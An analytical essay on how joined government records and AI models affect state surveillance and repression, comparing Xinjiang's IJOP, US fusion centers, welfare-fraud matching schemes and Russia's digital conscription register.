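| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

China's government has justified its measures in Xinjiang by citing real violence, including a 2014 bombing at a market in Urumqi that killed dozens of people. In March 2019, it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region over five years. Officials sent more people than that to camps in this one week, 22 for every person they detained on criminal grounds.

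The bulletin also lists problems with the records. Some of the people had moved away or died, and others were using someone else's identity documents or a phone registered under a false name. The command called anyone who was hard to check a "hidden danger" within a hidden danger, and told officials to go into homes, ask questions and find out where each person had gone. It did not flag fewer people in response. The problems limited the operation mainly by letting some people escape it for a while. With perfect records and all 5,508 people within reach, officials could have detained up to a third more people that week.

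Officials also combined tags, rating a person with several as more dangerous and prescribing harsher treatment. The calculation was hardly more complex than the LAPD's points system. Other bulletins from the same month describe even simpler searches. The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account with the same identity card three or more times since September 2015. For its *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), staff searched for people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, and found 1,535. Any ordinary database could run either search, since the first counts entries and the second compares two lists.

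We cannot tell from these totals how many of the 15,683 people would have been sent to a camp without IJOP. Officials also used older methods to find people. A leaked spreadsheet from Karakax county in Hotan prefecture gives reasons for the internment of 311 people, and the most common is having more children than the rules allowed. A local official would know how many children a family had from the family planning office or from living in the village.

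### What recent AI adds to Chinese policing

Better models have made the clearest difference in analyzing camera footage. China had about 176 million surveillance cameras in 2016, according to market research cited by Human Rights Watch. If all of the country's roughly two million police officers had watched the footage at once, each would have had about 88 cameras to follow.

Recognition software turns a face or number plate into a searchable record. In 2019 The New York Times reported on database records showing that police software in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had checked 500,000 times in one month whether passers-by were Uyghurs. The software can identify a person by face only if the police have a photograph with that person's name attached, which in China they can get from the national identity card system.

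After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model in January 2025 that anyone could download, police forces across China also said they had installed it or were testing it. They described using it to summarise case files, draft documents, search records using plain-language questions, and identify quarrels or people that might turn violent. Most of these claims come from police publicity and from companies selling the systems. They are good evidence that forces are buying language models, but only weak evidence that the models help officers solve more cases or find more dissidents.

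Summarizing and searching records are the most plausible of these uses, because language models do both well in other offices. Both would also suit IJOP, whose officers type free-text notes about each suspicious person or event. Simple rules can do little with these notes, but a language model could search a million of them for mentions of a cousin in Istanbul. Earlier software already handled some of this paperwork. By 2019, courts in Shanghai were using an iFlytek system to check criminal case files for gaps in the evidence and to display documents when a judge asked for them.

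Claims about predicting danger deserve more suspicion, partly because of IJOP's history. China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned company that built it, announced in March 2016 that it would collect data on people's everyday behaviour and use it to predict terrorism. Yet Human Rights Watch concluded from the November 2017 version of the app that much of the system still seemed to run on simple rules. The company later opened a laboratory in Urumqi with police researchers. The laboratory gave grants for studying patterns in people's movements and contacts, but these grants do not show that the police can use the results.

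OpenAI described a more recent plan in October 2025. It had banned an account, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, whose user wanted ChatGPT's help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. The request is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the police have built the system. The plan was to join two sets of records, and the language model's role was to help write the proposal.

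Newer AI models may save officials a lot of time. When IJOP was new, one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red and tired from keeping up with it. A model could fill in forms, sort the notes and perhaps dismiss the easiest alerts, such as one about a van that two brothers always share, but officers would still have to search houses and drive people to camps.

### Why the results differed so much

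Both systems joined records from many sources and used simple rules to pick people out. The Los Angeles police probably had better software for exploring connections between people, yet only the Xinjiang system led to mass detention. That difference has to come from what officials wanted, what they were allowed to do, how many of them there were and how much they minded being wrong, rather than from the joining of records or the quality of the models.

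Staffing was very different. From 2014, Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch residents, in addition to the police. If each of the 24,412 names in that June week took two officials half a day, the visits would have occupied about 3,500 people every day that week. The same task would have taken more than a third of the LAPD, which has just under 10,000 sworn officers for a city of almost four million. The officials in Xinjiang also gathered much of the data. IJOP combined existing records, such as vehicle registrations and electricity readings, with answers they had collected on doorsteps, so a state without those officials would have had less information about each resident.

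Xinjiang's officials also had less freedom to leave work undone. The app recorded where they were when they submitted information and scored their work for their superiors. Human Rights Watch notes that the authorities detained officials they thought disloyal, so failing to visit someone on the list could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities. In Los Angeles, by contrast, a union kept the location devices switched off.

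The power to detain people was at least as important. The police in the Compton case had to persuade a judge before they could search a car, while officials in Xinjiang could send people to a camp without a charge, a lawyer or a trial. American police could still harass people with repeated stops, and a high score made that more likely, but they could not jail anyone on the score alone.

Officials inside the American system could also refuse. A reviewer at DHS headquarters, for example, could cancel the draft about a Muslim reading list. In Xinjiang, the app had a category for similar religious activity, and the command criticised local officials for not checking people thoroughly enough. Chinese agencies often refuse to share data with one another, but the regional party leadership in Xinjiang wanted the records joined and the names followed up.

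These permissions affected how much errors mattered. The Senate investigators treated a useless report as a failure, and a wrongful arrest in Los Angeles could lead to a lawsuit. An official in Xinjiang risked little by sending a harmless person to a camp, but might be severely punished for releasing someone who later attacked a market. Under those incentives, officials can accept a rule that is nearly always wrong about terrorism.

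The two systems differed most in their aims. Fusion centers were looking for a few plotters among more than 300 million people, so almost any method would produce mainly false leads. Xinjiang's campaign targeted a much larger group. Official papers instructed police that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the grounds included using a foreign messaging app or returning from abroad. A list of everyone with WhatsApp is nearly useless for finding a bomber, but it is fairly accurate for identifying people with foreign contacts to detain.

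### How far two cases can take the argument

American police have had joined records for two decades without mass detention, so joining records is not enough to cause it. This refutes one strong version of the claim that state control is limited by a lack of data integration. IJOP's rules also show that a state can detain thousands of people without advanced prediction, although recognition software probably helped at the checkpoints.

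Joined data may have been important in Xinjiang. With the same staff and powers but separate records, officials might have detained fewer people, or just as many, chosen differently. Chen Quanguo, the party secretary who led the campaign, arrived in August 2016. Within about a year the region had advertised some 100,000 security jobs, introduced new rules against "extremism", begun collecting residents' DNA and started using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Detention totals are therefore not enough to separate the platform's effect from that of the other changes.

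Comparing Los Angeles with Xinjiang cannot show the relative importance of staff, permission, tolerance of error and aims, because the two places differ in all four. Los Angeles also has free newspapers, elections and independent courts, which Xinjiang lacks and which affect each of these factors.

A comparison within China would remove some of these differences. Human Rights Watch found that police elsewhere in the country were planning or building systems with the same basic design as IJOP, under the same party and with access to the same companies' software. Those regions have not interned people on anything near Xinjiang's scale, which suggests that the campaign and the powers that came with it mattered more than the platform. But Xinjiang also had more officials visiting homes, more checkpoints and more data on each resident, so several factors still differ at once.

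## Predicting who is a threat: what joined data and better models each add

American fusion centers struggled to find a few plotters in a huge population. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect any government that uses AI to identify its future opponents to have the same trouble. Wherever officials set the cut-off for a risk score, they will either punish harmless people, turning some of them into enemies, or miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

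### Ten threats in a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 per cent accurate. It would flag nearly all of the ten, but it would also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged would be a real threat.

Even a much better model would flag mostly harmless people. If the error rate fell to 0.1 per cent, the list would still include about 1,000 of them alongside the ten real threats. The two groups would be equal in size only if the model were about 99.999 per cent accurate, far beyond anything researchers have achieved in forecasting what people will do.

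Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people adapt to surveillance. Once the police treat certain words or routes as warning signs, opponents invent new slang or leave their phones at home, and a model trained on last month's behaviour goes out of date. Companies that sell such systems may also overstate their reliability, adding to the distortions that local officials introduce.

A list on which 999 of every 1,000 people are harmless still has some value to the police, because it cuts the number of people to consider by 99 per cent and loses almost none of the threats. Running a second test, equally accurate and unrelated to the first, on the 10,000 people listed would leave about 100 harmless people and the same ten threats. The second test would need new evidence about each person, and other agencies' records are an obvious place to look for it.

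### Adding evidence from other records

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new piece of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

A likelihood ratio (LR) measures how much more common a sign is among threats than among everyone else. The 99 per cent accurate system has an LR of 99 because it flags 99 per cent of threats and 1 per cent of other people.

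Suppose a government has no such system but can join five sets of records, each containing a sign that is ten times as common among threats. The odds for a random resident start at about 1 to 100,000. One sign raises them to 1 to 10,000, two signs to 1 to 1,000, and all five to even odds. Together, five fairly weak signs are worth as much as a single test with 99.999 per cent accuracy. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is true for a fixed set of evidence, but adding evidence can change the odds, which gives some support to the view that joined data matters more than better models.

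The police can still miss threats at even odds. If all ten threats show every sign, and 10 per cent of other people show each one, then ten threats and ten harmless people will have all five signs. But if only half of the threats show each sign, and 5 per cent of other people do, each sign's likelihood ratio is still 10, yet on average only 0.3 threats will have all five, so the police would usually find none of the threats. Accepting any four of the five signs would bring in about two of the ten threats and 30 harmless people, so the police would again face the dilemma over the cut-off.

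The calculation also requires the five sources to be independent, meaning that a harmless person who shows one sign is no more or less likely to show the others. Real records overlap. Ruth Keller's gift to a civil liberties group, her voting history and her subscription to a political magazine might all reflect her interest in politics, in which case an official who knows about the gift learns little from the subscription. Careful opponents also weaken the signs by giving in cash and canceling their subscriptions.

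The table starts with the case in which every threat shows every sign. In the rows with overlap, each sign after the first multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 10. In the rows with evasion, half the threats hide each sign, which halves its likelihood ratio.

| Five sources | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds that a person with all five signs is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, no evasion | 100,000 | 1 to 1 |
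| Independent, with evasion | 3,125 | 1 to 32 |
| Overlapping, no evasion | 810 | 1 to 123 |
| Overlapping, with evasion | 25 | 1 to 4,000 |

Evading surveillance can itself give people away. If hardly anyone except dissidents leaves their phone at home, doing so is strong evidence of dissent, but the evidence weakens as more people who aren't dissidents do the same. IJOP prompted officers to visit people whose phones had dropped off the network.

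Record linkage uses the same arithmetic but works much better than threat prediction because its evidence is stronger and more reliable. In the earlier example of finding Keller in a national register, a matching birth date multiplied the odds that a record was Keller's by about 24,000. Few facts about a person's habits or opinions change the odds of being a threat nearly as much. A birth date also stays the same, and Keller has no reason to hide it from the tax office.

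### Rulers who can live with false positives

The argument so far depends on threats being rare, but rulers partly control how rare they are by deciding who counts as a threat. If a government counts 5 per cent of a million residents as threats, the same 99 per cent accurate system correctly flags 49,500 of them and wrongly flags 9,500 other people, so 84 per cent of its flags are right. A broad definition of disloyalty makes prediction easier but leaves the government with many more people to deal with.

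Anastasopoulos and Lian also assume that false positives hurt the ruler, because officers waste time on them and people who see the innocent punished learn that obedience will not keep them safe. Their main example is China's zero-Covid policy. A health code gave each resident a green, yellow or red status that could decide whether they could travel or even leave home, and some people got a red code with no clear explanation. Protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of the rules since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

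The episode is good evidence that Chinese leaders will sometimes retreat. It is weaker evidence about mistakes in predicting dissent, because the codes were meant to track infection, lockdowns confined people whatever their code, and the policy was also hurting the economy. The authorities loosened the health rules but kept political control, and went on to detain or pressure some of the protesters.

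Other governments have tolerated far worse consequences. Iran's rulers survived the uprising of January 2026 through extreme violence, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have passed 30,000. A government willing to kill on that scale is unlikely to give up a watchlist just because most of the names on it are wrong. Officials in Xinjiang, likewise, had little to fear from detaining a harmless person. False positives matter to such rulers mainly when they take up officers needed elsewhere.

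Some evidence also suggests that AI can reduce unrest despite its errors. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese government purchases of facial recognition with records of local unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. However, facial recognition mainly helps police identify people, so the finding does not show that they can predict who will protest.

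### Forecasting lives from surveys and registers

Joined records could predict dissent only if they contain strong enough signs of it. No public research has measured the strength of those signs well, but several large tests have done so for other life events.

The best known is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of American families who had a child in a large city around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

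The organisers scored the entries with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for everything else. A simple formula with four variables picked by an expert did nearly as well. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, which suggests that the choice of method made little difference.

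Those six outcomes might have been unrepresentative, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* reports a median R² of 0.03. The median gain over a single-variable formula was 0.01, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the formula did better.

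The exceptions in the 2026 study were mostly things that change slowly or in regular ways, such as height, the parents' marriage and household income. Six years is also a long time to predict ahead, and a police force might care only about next week. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on data from about 2,100 families, and they note that newer models or governments' larger files might predict better.

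*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on eight years of Danish health and employment records, arranged as a sequence of events for each person. The model uses the type of neural network that underlies language models. It predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years with a score of 0.41, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That was 11 per cent better than the older methods. An older kind of network also predicted some personality traits from the same records, and Savcisens and colleagues attribute much of life2vec's versatility to the data.

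*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Dutch competition that has since tested these ideas with both kinds of data. In the competition, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All of them used a survey, and 45 also used linked government registers covering about six million people. The registers included taxes, jobs, schooling, benefits, housing and family ties, but not medical treatment.

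The best model using the registers correctly identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of those it predicted would have one did. Sivak and colleagues combine these two figures into an F1 score of 0.59. One team adapted life2vec and another trained a language model on life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method that combines many decision trees. Training on more than about 100,000 people made little further difference.

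The survey data did better with 987 training cases. The best survey model scored 0.76, and a simple formula that used only people's own plans for having children scored 0.64. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates these scores. Corrected for that, the best survey model scored 0.63. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the one using the registers still made larger errors, which suggests that six million linked records were a poor substitute for asking people what they intended to do.

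These figures allow a rough comparison with the imaginary threat detector. The model using the registers flagged 64 per cent of future parents and 9 per cent of other people, a likelihood ratio of about 7. That ratio would raise the odds that someone is a threat from 1 to 100,000 to only about 1 to 14,000. A stricter cut-off would give a higher ratio but flag fewer people. The model might also work less well on dissidents, who have good reason to hide information from the state, as prospective parents usually do not.

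Some of the remaining error was due to chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that even someone who knew every couple's intentions would score between 0.86 and 0.96. The actual scores were well below that range, so better information could still improve the forecasts. Nobody has a similar estimate for protest, which may depend on a rumour or a friend's arrest.

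Better models do sometimes help, and language models have improved a great deal since the Dutch competition in 2024. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people from a German survey. Given a person's life up to some point, the model predicted the next recorded event correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best older method. It predicted both the event and the person's age at the time correctly in 35.3 per cent of cases, against 15.0 per cent, so the gain was mostly in timing. Each model also started with the information that another event was coming, whereas a police force does not know whether most people will ever do anything of interest.

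Unlike birth records, political data is weakened by repression, which changes what people reveal. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang ran ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, through a model that a Chinese company uses to detect politically sensitive material. In this case, the limit was the content of the data. The model was less accurate under repression, most clearly during political crises, but data from freer countries helped.

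### Simple rules on joined records

Governments often join records to check whether people have obeyed a rule, which is a more modest aim than prediction. Three well-known schemes checked people on benefits this way, and their results had little to do with the quality of any AI model.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the income people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for the year, so the program divided the total by 26. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported earning nothing while he was on benefits. The program would spread his A$26,000 evenly over the year, count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight he was on benefits, and send him a bill.

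The government claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people in this way, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The New Daily (2023) reports that officials ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal, and that the Federal Court found it unlawful in 2019.

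According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019 and later reduced to zero all the debts it had calculated by averaging. This doesn't establish the error rate, since some recipients may really have been overpaid. In June 2026 a court approved a class action settlement over the scheme, the largest in Australian history. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

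Robodebt's joined records matched the right person to a correct annual income but didn't show when the person had earned the money. Payslips or employers' payroll records would have supplied those dates, which no model could have recovered from a yearly total. An honestly run program would have asked for payslips when it found a mismatch, rather than treating the mismatch as proof of a debt.

The Dutch system SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, looked for possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. A 2014 law let agencies combine up to 17 kinds of data, including debts, housing and education, and cities used the system in poor neighbourhoods. SyRI compared the files and listed addresses that seemed worth investigating. The government kept the risk model secret, though it told a court that SyRI did not learn patterns for itself.

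In 2019 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not uncovered a single new case of fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life, and secrecy made it impossible to check whether the risk model worked. That secrecy also means there is no reliable public error rate. The reported lack of results is evidence that joined records can be useless, but the reason is unclear and might be poor indicators, old data or too few investigators.

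Telangana, a state in southern India, built Samagra Vedika to combine records from about 30 government databases. It matched people by name, address and similar details, and officials used it to find households too well off for subsidised food. One rule excluded families that owned a car. In 2024 Al Jazeera and the Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, described the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. She had lost her ration card because the system confused her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

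Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, though not necessarily all because of Samagra Vedika. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations on the ground. By that July officials had reviewed 205,734 applications to restore cards and found 15,471 eligible, or 7.5 per cent. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because people who had moved, died or given up did not apply, and those who did probably had stronger cases than the rest.

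A better matching model might have told the two Syeds apart, provided the files also held a birth date or a full address. Better models and better data could each have prevented some of the harm from Samagra Vedika. So could a rule that nobody loses food until an official has visited.

### Finding, checking and predicting

These cases involve different tasks with different limits. When officials already know whom they want, they need a record of where the person is or control over a system that affects them. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite this as political abuse of the health codes. It required no prediction. Data was the main requirement, because the officials needed the depositors' identities and access to the code system.

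Recognition models matter when a person does not give their name. In 2019 the surveillance system in Moscow's underground identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had held a solo demonstration. A state with cameras also needs a photo register to match the footage against, and even then its model may not be good enough.

Checking a rule depends mostly on whether the records contain the fact the rule mentions. Robodebt had income for the wrong period, and SAVE had citizenship codes that were years out of date. Once the records contain the right fact, ordinary software can do the check.

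Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument is strongest for predicting dissent. The Dutch results suggest that joining more offices' files would help somewhat, and that a more sophisticated model of those files might add very little. The files don't record people's intentions. A government might learn some of these by reading private messages, and language models make it practical to read millions of them. Better models would then matter a great deal, but only to a government that could get the messages, and people who expected their messages to be read would write less.

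Rulers can also avoid having to predict who is a threat by punishing people for something already on record. A government that cannot tell which of its critics will join a protest can still penalise everyone who has given money to a civil liberties group, and it can identify a donor such as Ruth Keller from her tax return alone.

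## From a flag to a penalty: staff, automatic sanctions and measured effects

If an official finds Ruth Keller's gift in her tax return, the discovery harms her only if a person acts on it, for example by questioning or arresting her, or if a system she depends on refuses her something. If the motor vehicle office checks every renewal against a list of donors and refuses those on it, her licence will lapse without anyone visiting her. Acting in person takes staff time for every name on the list. Automatic refusal takes very little staff time, but it affects only people who need what the system controls.

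### Minxin Pei's argument about labour

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that surveillance in China relies mainly on people. In *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), he calls labour and organisation the "backbone" of the system, although press reports concentrate on cameras and databases. He assembled his figures from the yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments publish.

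China has fairly few secret police for its population. *The Sentinel State* (2024), an interview about the book in The Diplomat, gives Pei's estimate of about 100,000 agents in the main domestic security agency, out of some two million uniformed police. East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers, and China would need 8.4 million to match it per head. China manages with fewer because universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do much of the watching, coordinated by party committees. Pei also estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people, or about 1 per cent of the population, serve as general informants, mostly without pay. This estimate excludes the specialised informants whom the police recruit themselves.

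Pei estimates that two watchlists together cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, about as many as there are people watching them. Those listed include repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. Local officials and informants have to check where they are, and around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, five people may be assigned to a single target.

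They could not do this for everyone on the lists. If ten million people each needed five watchers for a week, the work would take 350 million working days, or about half a year for every police officer in China. If two officers instead visited each person once for half a day, the same force would need five days. Whether staffing is the limit therefore depends heavily on what the government wants done to each person. Pei thinks the system works fairly well while the lists are short, but could be overwhelmed if a slump drove another 1 per cent of the population to protest.

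Pei's sources may make labour look more important than it is. County yearbooks describe staff and campaigns, while the technical details of the surveillance systems are secret, and Pei says outsiders know little about how they work. He accepts that modern technology has "greatly enhanced" the party's capacity. The figures show that China uses an enormous number of people for surveillance, but they don't show how effective those people would be without joined records.

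### Grid staff and their phones

Neighbourhood staff do much of the daily work. Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* how Beijing's Dongcheng district began dividing its neighbourhoods into small cells in 2004. By the end of 2016, 93 per cent of China's urban communities and villages had adopted this "grid management". Each cell has a supervisor, a police officer and assistants, who use a phone app to report on residents and problems to a command centre, which can send reinforcements. In another Beijing district, officials recruited hundreds of delivery couriers as volunteers because couriers visit the same buildings every day.

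Grid staff have reasons to report inaccurately. Deng and colleagues write that staff may exaggerate or invent small problems, such as poor hygiene in a restaurant, to get credit for solving them. They may also leave out a protest that would make them look incompetent. Even with honest reports, the grid could not stop the protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022.

The best reply to Pei is that technology multiplies what each of these people can do. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, gives an example from an interview with a local official in Sichuan. When a petitioner on a blacklist books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Otherwise, somebody would have to watch the petitioner's home all year. Joining the blacklist to ticket sales replaces most of that watching, although officers still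 have to stop each journey in person.

A project called Bright-as-Snow extends this by letting local officials and volunteers view public camera footage on their phones and televisions. Pei may be right that people are the backbone of surveillance, but technology may still account for much of what they achieve. It complements officers when an alert directs them somewhere useful, and substitutes for them when it removes the need to post someone outside a door.

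Joining records does not always save much work. Police in Jiayuguan, a city of about 300,000 people in Gansu province, combined some 300 million pieces of data at a joint operations centre, or roughly a thousand for each resident. According to Deng and colleagues, the police reported using the centre to solve more than 460 cases of fraud and theft between 2017 and 2019 and to arrest just over 30 suspects, about one a month.

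### Health codes and the Henan depositors

China's health codes took far less work per person restricted. During the pandemic, guards, drivers and shop staff across the country checked people's phones for a green code before letting them in, so anyone who could change the colour of a person's code could keep that person off a train.

Officials in Henan used this power in June 2022 against the bank depositors mentioned in the previous section, who were travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. City investigators later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without a medical reason. Stopping that many travellers would otherwise have taken a large police operation, but people outside the police were already staffing the checks.

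The codes delayed the protest but did not prevent it. After a public outcry the city punished five officials, and in July about a thousand depositors gathered outside a branch of the central bank. Red codes, which could stop people at checkpoints, could not stop a crowd that had already arrived. This time the authorities used force, and men in plain clothes dragged and beat protesters.

### Russia's conscription register

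Russia is building similar refusals into its military draft. Officials once had to deliver a summons in person, so a man could often avoid conscription by not answering the door. When Russia mobilised reservists in 2022, a man who ignored the summons faced at most a fine of 3,000 roubles, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026).

A law of April 2023 gave electronic summonses the same force as paper ones and attached automatic penalties to them. A summons now counts as delivered seven days after it enters the register, even if the recipient never opens it, as the news site RuNews24 (2026) explains. He may not leave the country from the day officials enter the summons in the register. If he fails to report within 20 days of the date in the summons, he also faces bans on driving, borrowing money, and registering a business, vehicle or property,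 according to the European Union Agency for Asylum's *Delivery of conscription summonses*.

The register combines addresses, jobs, education, tax filings, pensions and medical records, according to The Moscow Times (2025). In June 2026 Meduza's *Russia’s military registry now knows where draft-age men actually live* (2026) reported that the register also contained addresses that men had not disclosed. This process does not require a capable AI model. The register has to hold a notice under the right man's name, and the border guard's computer has to be able to find it.

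The penalties came much later than the law. Tests exposed security flaws, and the government postponed the launch. In November 2024 some men in Moscow received notices forbidding them to leave Russia, but a group that advises conscripts had not heard of officials stopping anyone. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow conscripts issued notices barring them from leaving the country* (2024) quotes the group as calling the notices "nothing more than intimidation". Meanwhile, police were still finding conscripts through mass raids.

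By May 2025 the register's website no longer described it as a test in three regions, and The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025) treated this as a national launch. The first reported travel ban came that September, when border guards turned back a 28-year-old man going on holiday, a few days after he received a notice to attend a medical examination, according to IStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025).

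One emigrant quoted in Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) said the other penalties still barely existed at the end of 2025. That December, Grigory Sverdlin, the founder of Idite Lesom, a group that helps men avoid military service, said hackers had paralysed the register. The Moscow Times' *Cyberattack Paralyzes Russia’s Military Registration Database* (2025) reports that the Defence Ministry called this "fake news" and said the register was working normally.

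Enforcement grew in 2026. Conscription in Russia now runs all year, and even a notice asking a man to update his details triggers a travel ban. In March, lawyers began hearing from more men who had been refused a driving licence or a property transfer. Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026) describes these as among the first restrictions that the register had "actually communicated to other state bodies".

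This delay is some of the better evidence that a lack of data integration can limit a government. Russia's parliament authorised the penalties 29 months before the first reported travel ban and nearly three years before the first reports of other refusals. Russia had border guards and licensing clerks throughout, so the best explanation for the new refusals is that they could now see the restriction. However, the government also wrote further rules during those years and may have chosen to enforce the law gradually, so some of the delay could have been political.

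By August 2026, border guards were stopping more men. *In Russia, conscripts are increasingly not allowed to leave the country*, a Ukrainian news report, gives figures from the group Idite Lesom for 73 men who tried to leave directly from Russia. Guards refused 23 of them. In the last two weeks of August they refused 14 of 23 men, which implies that they had refused 9 of the previous 50. The group warns that its cases are not representative, since men contact it when they already have a notice or expect trouble.

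Faults in the data caused both missed and mistaken stops at the border. The EU agency also describes cases in which border control failed to detect a summons. Other men found out about a ban only at passport control. One man checked the register before flying to Yerevan and saw no restriction, but guards turned him away and his status changed a few minutes later. A man from Novosibirsk had his summons cancelled, but guards stopped him again two days later, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026).

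In September the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) described a 24-year-old reservist who had answered a summons in November 2025 and received a mobilisation order in person. The register recorded that he "did not appear", and guards at Krasnodar airport barred him from leaving. Such an error harms the man but hardly weakens the Russian government, whose control is limited by missed summonses, not by wrongly stopping men it wanted to keep in the country anyway.

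The authorities have since involved notaries. In September 2026 rights groups said that some notaries were refusing to certify powers of attorney that would let someone else represent a conscript at the draft office (Meduza, *Some Russian notaries won’t certify powers of attorney for draft-age men*, 2026). Without one, the conscript has to appear in person. In October The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) reported that the national notaries' chamber had circulated a letter on restrictions for men aged 18 to 30, and that notaries now had to check the men's military registration.

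Even a perfect register cannot enlist anyone by itself. The restrictions tied to it give a man reasons to report to the draft office, but one who does not plan to travel, drive or borrow can hold out, and police still have to find him. More men may also hold out over time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue from Chinese evidence that digital surveillance at first makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

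### The Golden Shield and public spending

Individual cases cannot show how much joined records or better models add to a government's control on average. Xu tried to measure this for the Golden Shield, a police surveillance programme that China's central government began funding in 2001. In his theory, a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people with ordinary complaints spends money on welfare to keep everyone reasonably content. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

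The first phase of the programme joined local population databases into a national network and added a list of people for special monitoring. It also put identity card readers in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 police bureaus for completing this phase well. Xu treats their areas as having finished early and the other 280 or so as having finished later, and compares how spending changed in each:

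$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{early}} - (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{late}}$$

Subtracting the change in county spending in the later group from the change in the early areas removes the effect of anything that raised spending everywhere, such as national economic growth. This method shows that counties in the early areas spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A method that instead allows for the previous year's spending gives 3.6 per cent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. In a separate calculation, welfare spending per county grew by about 31 million yuan less in the early areas, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more.

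This is the closest either study comes to measuring integration, but the first phase also collected new data and monitored the internet. The award is a doubtful measure of which bureaus had a working system, because the ministry may have rewarded bureaus that were more ambitious or better run. The spending data end in 2007, two years after the first phase finished. More security spending also doesn't necessarily mean more control, and some of it went to fighting ordinary crime.

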